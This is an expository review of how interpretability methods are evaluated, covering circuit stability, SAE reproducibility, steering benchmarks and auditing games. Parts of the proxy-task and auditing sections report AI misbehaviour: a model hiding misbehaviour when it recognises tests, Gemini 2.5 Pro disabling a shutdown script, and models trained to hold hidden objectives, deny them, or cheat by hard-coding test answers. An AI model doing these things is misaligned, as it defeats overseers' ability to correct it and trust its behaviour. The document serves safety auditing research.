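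A good score on a random network can be a true positive, because random networks still carry structure from their inputs. Random embeddings give each word its own vector, and random layers do not erase the differences between them, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to occur in negative reviews. The activations then contain information about sentiment that did not come from training. The group accepts this and says that what matters is how much the trained network adds. The comparison with random networks is therefore essential to a claim that a model has learned to represent sentiment, but less important for a monitor that only has to detect it. Training may also have added something even if the trained network does not beat the random ones. BERT's later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the random networks, which a larger test might have confirmed.

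Another baseline shuffles the labels, much as control tasks do, to test whether the probe could have fitted them on its own. Rotating the activation space tests whether a finding depends on individual neurons. This test is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn the rotated direction. A partly trained copy of the model can show whether a result appears before the model acquires the ability in question.

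The group goes further and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. The best explanation has the lowest average error:

average error = mean distance between the network's answer and the explanation's answer, over all questions

With interchange interventions, each question is what the network will output after a particular swap, and the error is 0 or 1, so the average error is 1 minus interchange intervention accuracy. A study should report this error with its uncertainty, compare it with stated alternatives such as random networks, and list any other explanations that fit equally well. Under the framework, a researcher can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers can at least see the choice. The group exempts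 exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Random networks can reveal an instrument's false positives, but researchers need a network with a known mechanism to test whether the instrument finds mechanisms that are there.

*Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in a language called RASP, whose operations correspond to things that attention heads and MLPs can do. The tiny model that Miller and colleagues used, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x", comes from a two-step program:

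1. At each position, write 1 if the character is "x" and 0 if it is not.
2. At each position, average these numbers over all positions so far.

The compiler gives every variable (the character, its position, the result of step 1 and the final share) its own coordinates in the residual stream. An MLP carries out step 1, and an attention head that attends equally to every position so far carries out step 2. The compiler works out the weights directly, without training, so researchers know what each component does.

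Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones because their variables have their own coordinates and so are never in superposition. *Tracr* acknowledges limits in expressivity, efficiency and realism, and predicts that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise, a set of 86 small transformers with trained weights but known circuits. The researchers assign each variable of a program, such as one written for Tracr, to particular components of a transformer. They then train the transformer towards three goals:

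- Its outputs match the program's.
- Swapping an assigned component's activation between inputs changes the output as the program predicts.
- Swapping the activation of a component outside the circuit doesn't change the output.

An earlier training method without the third goal failed to produce the intended circuits. When the researchers used the finished models to compare search methods, ACDC found the true circuits much more accurately than subnetwork probing, an older method that trains a mask. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Researchers can also use known circuits to test the scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, another circuit sometimes scored better on faithfulness than the known one.

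Success on these models may not transfer to models trained on language. Each InterpBench model runs one small algorithm, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks. The third training goal also rules out backup heads like GPT-2 small's, because components outside the circuit must not affect the output. A search method that works only when there are no backups could therefore do well on InterpBench and badly on GPT-2.

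*InterpBench* describes its models as a worst-case test, on the grounds that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on leading language models. This is a reasonable minimum standard, but failures need checking too. Miller and colleagues showed that three search methods appeared to fail on compiled models only because the reference circuit assumed a different kind of ablation. Synthetic data can also be harder than real data in some respects, as with the heavily overlapping features that Korznikov and colleagues used to test SAEs.

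In an early study, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. The synthetic circuits, which were hard-coded into their models, met the criteria, while those that researchers had discovered in transformers met them to varying degrees. This may be because the discovered circuits are inaccurate or because trained networks don't divide neatly into circuits. The tests take the circuit as given, so they can't show whether a second search would have found a different one, a question that later work has examined.

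### Repeating the measurement

Barez and colleagues define three scores for stability:

cross-seed agreement = average similarity between the results of two runs with different random seeds, over all pairs of runs

hyperparameter sensitivity = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, over all settings tried

paraphrase consistency = average over prompts of (1 − variance of s / mean of s²)

In the last formula, s is the intervention effect, and the variance and mean are over paraphrases of a single prompt.

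If a method scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 under three settings, its hyperparameter sensitivity is 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. Trying more settings can widen the range but not narrow it, so the sensitivities from two studies are comparable only if both vary the same hyperparameters in the same way. For paraphrase consistency, suppose a component has effects of 3 and 1 on two wordings of a prompt. The variance is 1 and the mean square is 5, so the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Effects of 4 and 0 give 0.5, although the component matters for only one of the wordings. Effects of 2 and −2 give 0.

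None of these scores measures whether a result is correct. A method that returned the same ten heads for every prompt and every seed would have perfect cross-seed agreement.

For circuits, the usual measure of similarity is the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) used it to study circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were the Mary-and-John prompts, the Greater-Than task, and matching a verb to a singular or plural noun. For the main test, they created 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement (the *bootstrap*) and searched for a circuit with each. They also tried new datasets and paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs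 from the model's.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled by bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.561 means that they share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an index of at least 0.8 under the bootstrap, which corresponds to 89%. They did not paraphrase the verb prompts, so the last row of the table covers fewer tasks than the first, and the table therefore doesn't establish that paraphrasing matters less than resampling.

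Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to differences between prompts. Even when they patched single connections exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. But an average can still be reliable if there are enough prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 prompts leaves a standard error of about 3% of the mean. The cut-off for including connections in the circuit may matter more, because when many connections have similar scores, a small change in the data decides which of them are included. Méloux and colleagues mention such borderline connections as a possible explanation for some of their results.

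The search settings also had a large effect. On the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven configurations gave circuits with almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but their Jaccard index with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. Differences in size account for part of this range, since a circuit with 10 connections can't have an index above 0.36 with one that has 28. On the Mary-and-John prompts, the circuits had 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap between them is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

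*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* attributes some of the instability under resampling to EAP-IG's formula, which multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient. The study's method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, then adds up the products. In tests with four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

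Different wordings are a harder problem. When the study extracted a separate circuit for each verb prompt in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits of one group barely overlapped with those of the other. The study argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. However, the two groups suggest that there could be far fewer circuits than templates. Circuits with different connections can also carry out the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found for copying.

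### SAE features across seeds

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs first requires pairing their latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent with a different one in the other SAE to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

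Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160m with the same data in the same order, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of latents occurred in only one of them. Many of these had poor descriptions, but some had very good ones, so a single SAE probably misses features that people could interpret. Agreement was higher with smaller SAEs, longer training and the older ReLU design.

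Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model uses. Two other studies, summarised by Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, make the disagreement between SAEs look less serious. One found that different SAEs' features span similar spaces. The other found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur. Two SAEs may therefore describe the same subspace using different directions, in which case claims about the subspace would still hold after retraining, even though claims about individual directions would not.

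Ghosh and colleagues also tested how much data SAEs need to learn reproducible features. They compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. But the SAE trained on 5 million tokens already scored close to the reference on reconstruction and sparse probing. Good scores on those tests are therefore no evidence that another training run would find the same latents.

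### Many explanations for one network

If repeated runs disagree only because of noise, more data should make them agree. But several incompatible explanations might fit a network perfectly even with unlimited data, a problem statisticians call *non-identifiability*. Unstable results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively or nearly so. Each network had two inputs and two small hidden layers, and learned a logical function such as XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They searched for explanations in two ways:

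- *Circuit first*: run each part of the network on its own, keep the parts that compute the function perfectly, and find every way to label their neurons as logic gates that fits the activations.
- *Algorithm first*: take an algorithm that computes the function, and find every set of neurons that matches its variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

One XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer had 85 perfect circuits. These had an average of 536 valid labellings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

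As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

The raw counts overstate the problem. Adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, which the search counts separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a neuron's activations can often be divided into "true" and "false" in several places, and each division can correspond to a different gate. A task with more varied inputs would rule out many of these labels. The finding that two different algorithms both passed the interchange test perfectly is harder to dismiss.

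Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different, but say someone would have to show why the problem disappears at larger scales. As a first step, they trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is better evidence about realistic data than about scale.

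Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always help researchers choose between circuits. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does an equally simple circuit with only B. Researchers can test these candidates further by intervening on the nodes. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every such intervention. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

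One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a model, it may not matter that another would work as well. But two explanations of a network may agree on every input tested and disagree on new ones, whereas the two forms of mechanics always agree.

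People who believe that a network runs one particular algorithm need stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, which would include showing that the parts it leaves out have no causal role. They also suggest combining several criteria.

When several explanations fit the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. Together they can still support firm conclusions. If every circuit that passes the tests contains the same neuron, researchers can be more confident about that neuron than about any one of the circuits.

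## Measuring usefulness on practical tasks

The metrics covered so far mostly measure whether a description of a model is accurate. We can also judge an interpretability tool by its *uplift*, how much it raises the user's success rate on a task. Explanation utility makes the same comparison, but the tasks in this section are closer to what developers need, such as changing what a model writes or finding a behaviour that it hides. Uplift depends on the alternative as much as on the tool, because a tool that supplies correct information has no uplift if the user could get the same information by asking the model.

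### The case for proxy tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team gave up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. They now regard this as a tactical mistake, because nobody knew how reducing the error without eliminating it would affect what SAEs could do.

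They recommend measuring progress on *proxy tasks* instead. A proxy task is an objective task on today's models that gives empirical feedback and tracks a more distant goal, such as detecting deception in future models. Success on a good proxy would convince researchers that they had come closer to the real goal.

Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a *steering vector*, a direction associated with test awareness, from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method. The increase is evidence that test awareness had hidden the misbehaviour only if random vectors of the same length have a smaller effect.

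Nanda and colleagues also advise trying the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve a model's internals. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

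### Useful without being understood

A tool can succeed at a task without revealing a mechanism. The steering vector made the audit more informative, but it didn't show how Claude recognises a test. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the field can't pursue both understanding and better task scores, because pursuing scores displaces work on understanding. It gives the example of natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be made up.

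Proxies can also be gamed. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. They recommend regularly checking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong review that supports their approach, objects that they never explain how a researcher would notice such a divergence. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

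The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Nanda and colleagues want some researchers to keep doing curiosity-driven work and accept a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. The Mary-and-John circuit meets that standard because researchers used it to predict that an extra sentence about Mary would cause errors. But a high score on a task does not by itself support a claim about mechanism.

### AxBench: detecting and steering concepts

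*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives on two tasks. It uses 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Supervised methods get 144 training examples per concept.

In *concept detection*, a method scores passages for the presence of a concept, and the metric is AUROC. Some negative examples are deliberately hard, because they use a related word in a different sense. In *steering*, the method has to make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Most of the interpretability methods add a multiple of a direction to the activations:

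steered activation = activation + strength × direction

If the strength is too low, the concept doesn't appear, and if it is too high, the text falls apart. AxBench therefore tries 14 strengths, picks the best one on half of the instructions and reports the score on the other half. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

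steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't make up for broken text by mentioning the concept more often.

The table shows averages over the four layers. AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights.

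| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting steered the models best, and its lead over ReFT-r1 was much larger on the 9B model than on the 2B model. SAEs did worse than difference of means at both detecting concepts and steering, even though the concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents. Those descriptions were partly responsible. Choosing latents with labelled examples instead raised detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so suitable latents often existed under another description. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

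The detection scores are weak evidence about the models' internals, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. The linear probe shows that they also don't predict how well a direction steers a model. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared directions found by logistic regression and by difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected better and difference of means steered better. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, so a direction needs to be tested separately for each use.

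Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They labelled latents by matching their activity to the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. After filtering for latents likely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches from each site. On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several sites steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had scored about 0.6 on that model, but prompting remained better.

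Part of this gain comes from choosing favourable cases. AxBench tests steering on a given concept whether or not the SAE represents it well, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only latents with a good match. Even under the original descriptions, their latents steered better than random ones, so the new labels can't explain the whole improvement. This shows that some SAE latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have one for the concept a user needs.

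### DeepMind's negative result for SAEs

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), DeepMind's team, including Kramár, had already tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The researchers expected a probe on a few interpretable latents to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe on the whole activation.

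The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A single latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could fit it but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also generalised worse than one on the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

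The team then made SAE research a lower priority. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. A detection task can't measure that kind of discovery, because the researcher chooses the concept in advance.

### Finding planted behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or quirk, and often train it not to reveal it. Such a model is called a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Investigators who don't know the objective or quirk then try to find it, so the game tests discovery directly.

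In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then tried to discover this objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and they succeeded using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Since no team had only the weights or only the data, the experiment can't show how much each helped. Four teams are also too few for a reliable success rate.

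Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B by combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattery, a hidden loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

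The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows the agent's success rate with some of the additional tools. *Prefilling* fixes the first words of the model's answer, *user sampling* makes the model write the user's next message, and *text completion* makes it continue plain text outside the chat format. In the assisted versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts for the tool.

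| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that use the model's internals beat ordinary chat for some ways of training the model but not others. The agent did best with these tools on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, its success rate averaged 46.9% with five internal tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On models that had learned from example conversations, with the same training against confession, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. With the stronger training against confession, internal tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to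 3.8 percentage points. Assisted prompting did better than internal tools even on the models where those tools did best.

The assisted versions show why researchers should design the comparison without internals as carefully as the tool under test. Text completion added nothing when the agent had to write its own prompts, and in two thirds of the runs where it was available, the agent never used it. Better prompts for the same tool raised success by about 23 points. Compared only with ordinary chat, internal tools would have looked like the best way to audit some of these models.

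A tool can also reveal relevant evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. SAE latents pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. SAEs helped more with detecting opposition to AI regulation, raising successes from 1 of 16 runs to 8, although assisted prefilling reached 15. These success rates depend on both the tool and the agent, so a better agent could change the ranking.

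The scoring does little to measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses don't lower the score. False alarms matter in practice because models steered towards honesty often generated false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then pursued. Audits of models with nothing planted would show how often a tool leads an investigator to report a problem that isn't there.

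### When the model explains itself

Internal tools should matter most when a model's own account is missing or wrong. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed its own hidden rule based on one to four of the facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation.

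An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and predicted its decisions on 90 new cases.

| Information besides the ten decisions | True explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE latents | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
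| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| None, with a decision-tree search | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

When the model told the truth, asking it worked best. In the other two groups, the best tool was relevance patching, a refinement of attribution patching, with an uplift of about four to five points. Zhong and colleagues explained this by checking what the tools' scores depended on. For facts with two possible values, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, after accounting for which fact it was and its value. It explained at most about 2% for SAEs and the logit lens, which mostly showed what was in the input rather than what the model used to decide.

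The last row of the table weakens the case for internal tools. It comes from a simple program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a majority vote among them. When explanations were false, the program came within 0.2 points of relevance patching without access to the model's internals. It had the advantage of being given the form of the rules, but its success suggests that some of the apparent uplift came from the agent's poor use of the ten examples.

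### How the planting affects the result

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave traces of that topic in a model's activations, even when the model processes unrelated text. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion parameters each. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method.

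An investigator using an activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% in a more realistic set-up, where the researchers worked the quirk into one stage of the model's original training. It was 16.3% for models that learned the quirk by imitating the answers of another model that had it. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the family the researchers tested. The ranking of methods often changed with the quirk, the base model or the tool, so a tool's success on one kind of planted model is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

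Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the *Pando* training had damaged the models' ability to chat and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method, which taught the same rules from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. In 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens's success also correlated with the model's general knowledge (0.76). Training methods differed between those 19 models, so the correlation alone doesn't show that damage causes the logit lens to fail.

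These results suggest that an audit benchmark needs at least several planting methods and tests of whether each model otherwise behaves like the original. Even then, the planted behaviours are not natural, and Nanda and colleagues consider model organisms artificial enough that findings about them may reflect quirks that don't generalise.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools for examining models' internals on odd behaviours that no one had deliberately planted. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in models' answers to prompts, most of them from real users, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made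 the error in only 1 of 30.

The evaluation turns such experiments into prediction questions. A second agent sees the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. The agent can consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times.

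None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation alone for either of the two main models studied. The researchers got the same result with predictors from three companies. They also had another AI model optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the result. The tools affected the agent's answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled it. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

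The result applies only to tools that read activations. The researchers excluded patching and steering because an agent that can intervene on the model could approximate the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. The test also covers only which words in the prompt caused a behaviour, not how the network turned those words into an answer, so a tool could describe that computation correctly and still show no uplift.

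## Combining scores into an overall assessment

A circuit can meet one criterion and fail another, so judging a claim about it requires a way to combine conflicting results. The main options are a single number, a profile of separate judgements, and a protocol that fixes in advance which tests to run.

### A single number

The invented circuit from earlier, circuit A, has a sufficiency of 0.90, a necessity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.75. Its stability score is 0.40, the cross-seed agreement when the search is repeated with new random seeds. A second invented circuit, B, scores 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.70 on the same four criteria. A researcher could combine each circuit's scores using the ordinary average, the minimum or the harmonic mean, which AxBench uses for steering.

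| Rule | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic mean puts A first because it lets high sufficiency make up for poor stability. A gain of 0.10 in one exactly cancels a loss of 0.10 in the other. Under the harmonic mean, the same loss of stability would lower A's score by 0.07, while the gain in sufficiency would raise it by only 0.01. But a reader who sees 0.63 can't tell which score is low. The minimum reflects only the lowest score, so a circuit that scored 0.40 on all four criteria would tie with A.

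Weights can reverse the ranking too. If stability gets half of the total weight, the arithmetic means become 0.59 for A and 0.68 for B. If sufficiency gets half, they become 0.76 and 0.68. Any choice of weights, including equal weights, needs a reason based on the purpose of the assessment. Someone who plans to delete the circuit from a model has good reason to weight specificity heavily, because the deletion could damage other behaviours. Assessors should record their reason before they know the scores, because otherwise they could pick weights to suit the result.

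The four scores also have no common unit. With ten control behaviours instead of one, A's specificity would drop to 0.23 and its arithmetic mean to 0.56. Specificity would replace stability as A's weakest score, even though the circuit had not changed.

Averaging also discards information that comes from comparing results. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Together, these results suggest that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. An average of the two effects would show only that the region matters.

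### A profile of separate judgements

The website Mechanistic Validity, whose overview names no authors, sets out a framework for judging claims about circuits without a summary score. Its *Design Principles* explains that a circuit with strong causal evidence from one model could get the same score as one with moderate evidence from two model families, even though they support different claims.

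The May 2026 version of Mechanistic Validity goes from test to verdict in five layers. Instruments produce results, which fall into six families of evidence: causal, structural, representational, behavioural, information-theoretic and measurement. The results count towards 27 criteria, which fall under five types of validity. The combination of criteria met determines the verdict.

| Validity type | Question | One of its criteria |
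|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the thing named in the claim well defined? | A result stated in advance would disprove the claim |
| Measurement | Is the instrument trustworthy? | The score clearly exceeds those of random vectors and untrained models |
| Internal | Does the component cause the behaviour? | Ablation weakens the behaviour under at least two methods |
| External | Does the finding hold elsewhere? | The mechanism appears in another model family |
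| Interpretive | Does the description match the evidence? | The researchers have addressed competing mechanisms |

The types build on one another. The measurement has to be sound before the causal question makes sense, and the causal result has to hold in one model before it can generalise to others. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* gives the example of an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.48, which looks like causal evidence until it is compared with the 0.44 that random vectors score.

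A verdict places the claim in one of five tiers. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines them roughly as follows:

- *Proposed*: the claim is testable and someone has measured something, but nobody has shown a causal effect.
- *Causally suggestive*: ablating the component weakens the behaviour more than ablating random components of the same size.
- *Mechanistically supported*: the component is also sufficient, its effect is specific, and the result is consistent and reliable.
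- *Triangulated*: methods with different assumptions identify the same mechanism, which also appears on new kinds of prompts or in a model of another size.
- *Validated*: the account is complete within a stated scope.

Two verdicts are not part of this order. *Underdetermined* means that several mechanisms fit the evidence equally well, and *disconfirmed* means that the evidence contradicts the claim.

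A claim moves up only if it meets every condition of the next tier, so its weakest dimension limits its tier. The numerical thresholds are conventions. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* sets the reliability threshold at 0.7, and Mechanistic Validity's *Criteria* requires an instrument to detect real circuits with an AUROC of at least 0.85. Circuits with reliabilities of 0.69 and 0.71 hardly differ, but they can end up in different tiers.

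If circuit A's stability of 0.40 counts as its reliability, A can't be mechanistically supported, however high its sufficiency. Mechanistic Validity keeps any claim with unreliable measurements at "proposed", the same tier as probing results that nobody has tested by intervention. Yet the site places the Mary-and-John circuit one tier higher, while noting that nobody reported the reliability of the circuit's main score. Applied this way, the rule favors researchers who never measure reliability over those who measure it and find it poor.

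The tiers are not settled either. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* ranks "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported" and says that no published paper has reached "validated". Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, however, lists two claims as validated, both limited to toy models: how a small transformer performs modular addition, and the theory of superposition. A tier is therefore informative only when reported with the conditions behind it. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* partly addresses this by requiring each verdict to name the component, the behaviour, the model and task, the tier and the level of description. A partial verdict must also list the validity types that nobody has addressed, which makes it harder for later papers to cite the tier without the gaps.

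### The Mary-and-John claim under audit

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies all 27 criteria to the claim that 26 heads in GPT-2 small detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other name. The following totals of its judgements count qualified passes as passes.

| Validity type | Passed | Partial or disputed | Untested or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Internal | 2 | 1 | 2 |
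| External | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Measurement | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretive | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The audit's overall verdict is "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported". The circuit gets credit for necessity, sufficiency and a coherent account of its steps. The largest gap is specificity. The audit lists twelve tests, ablating each of three circuits and measuring the effect on each of four tasks, but only one has a result. Without the other eleven, we can't rule out that the circuit's 26 heads are a general bottleneck for handling sentences.

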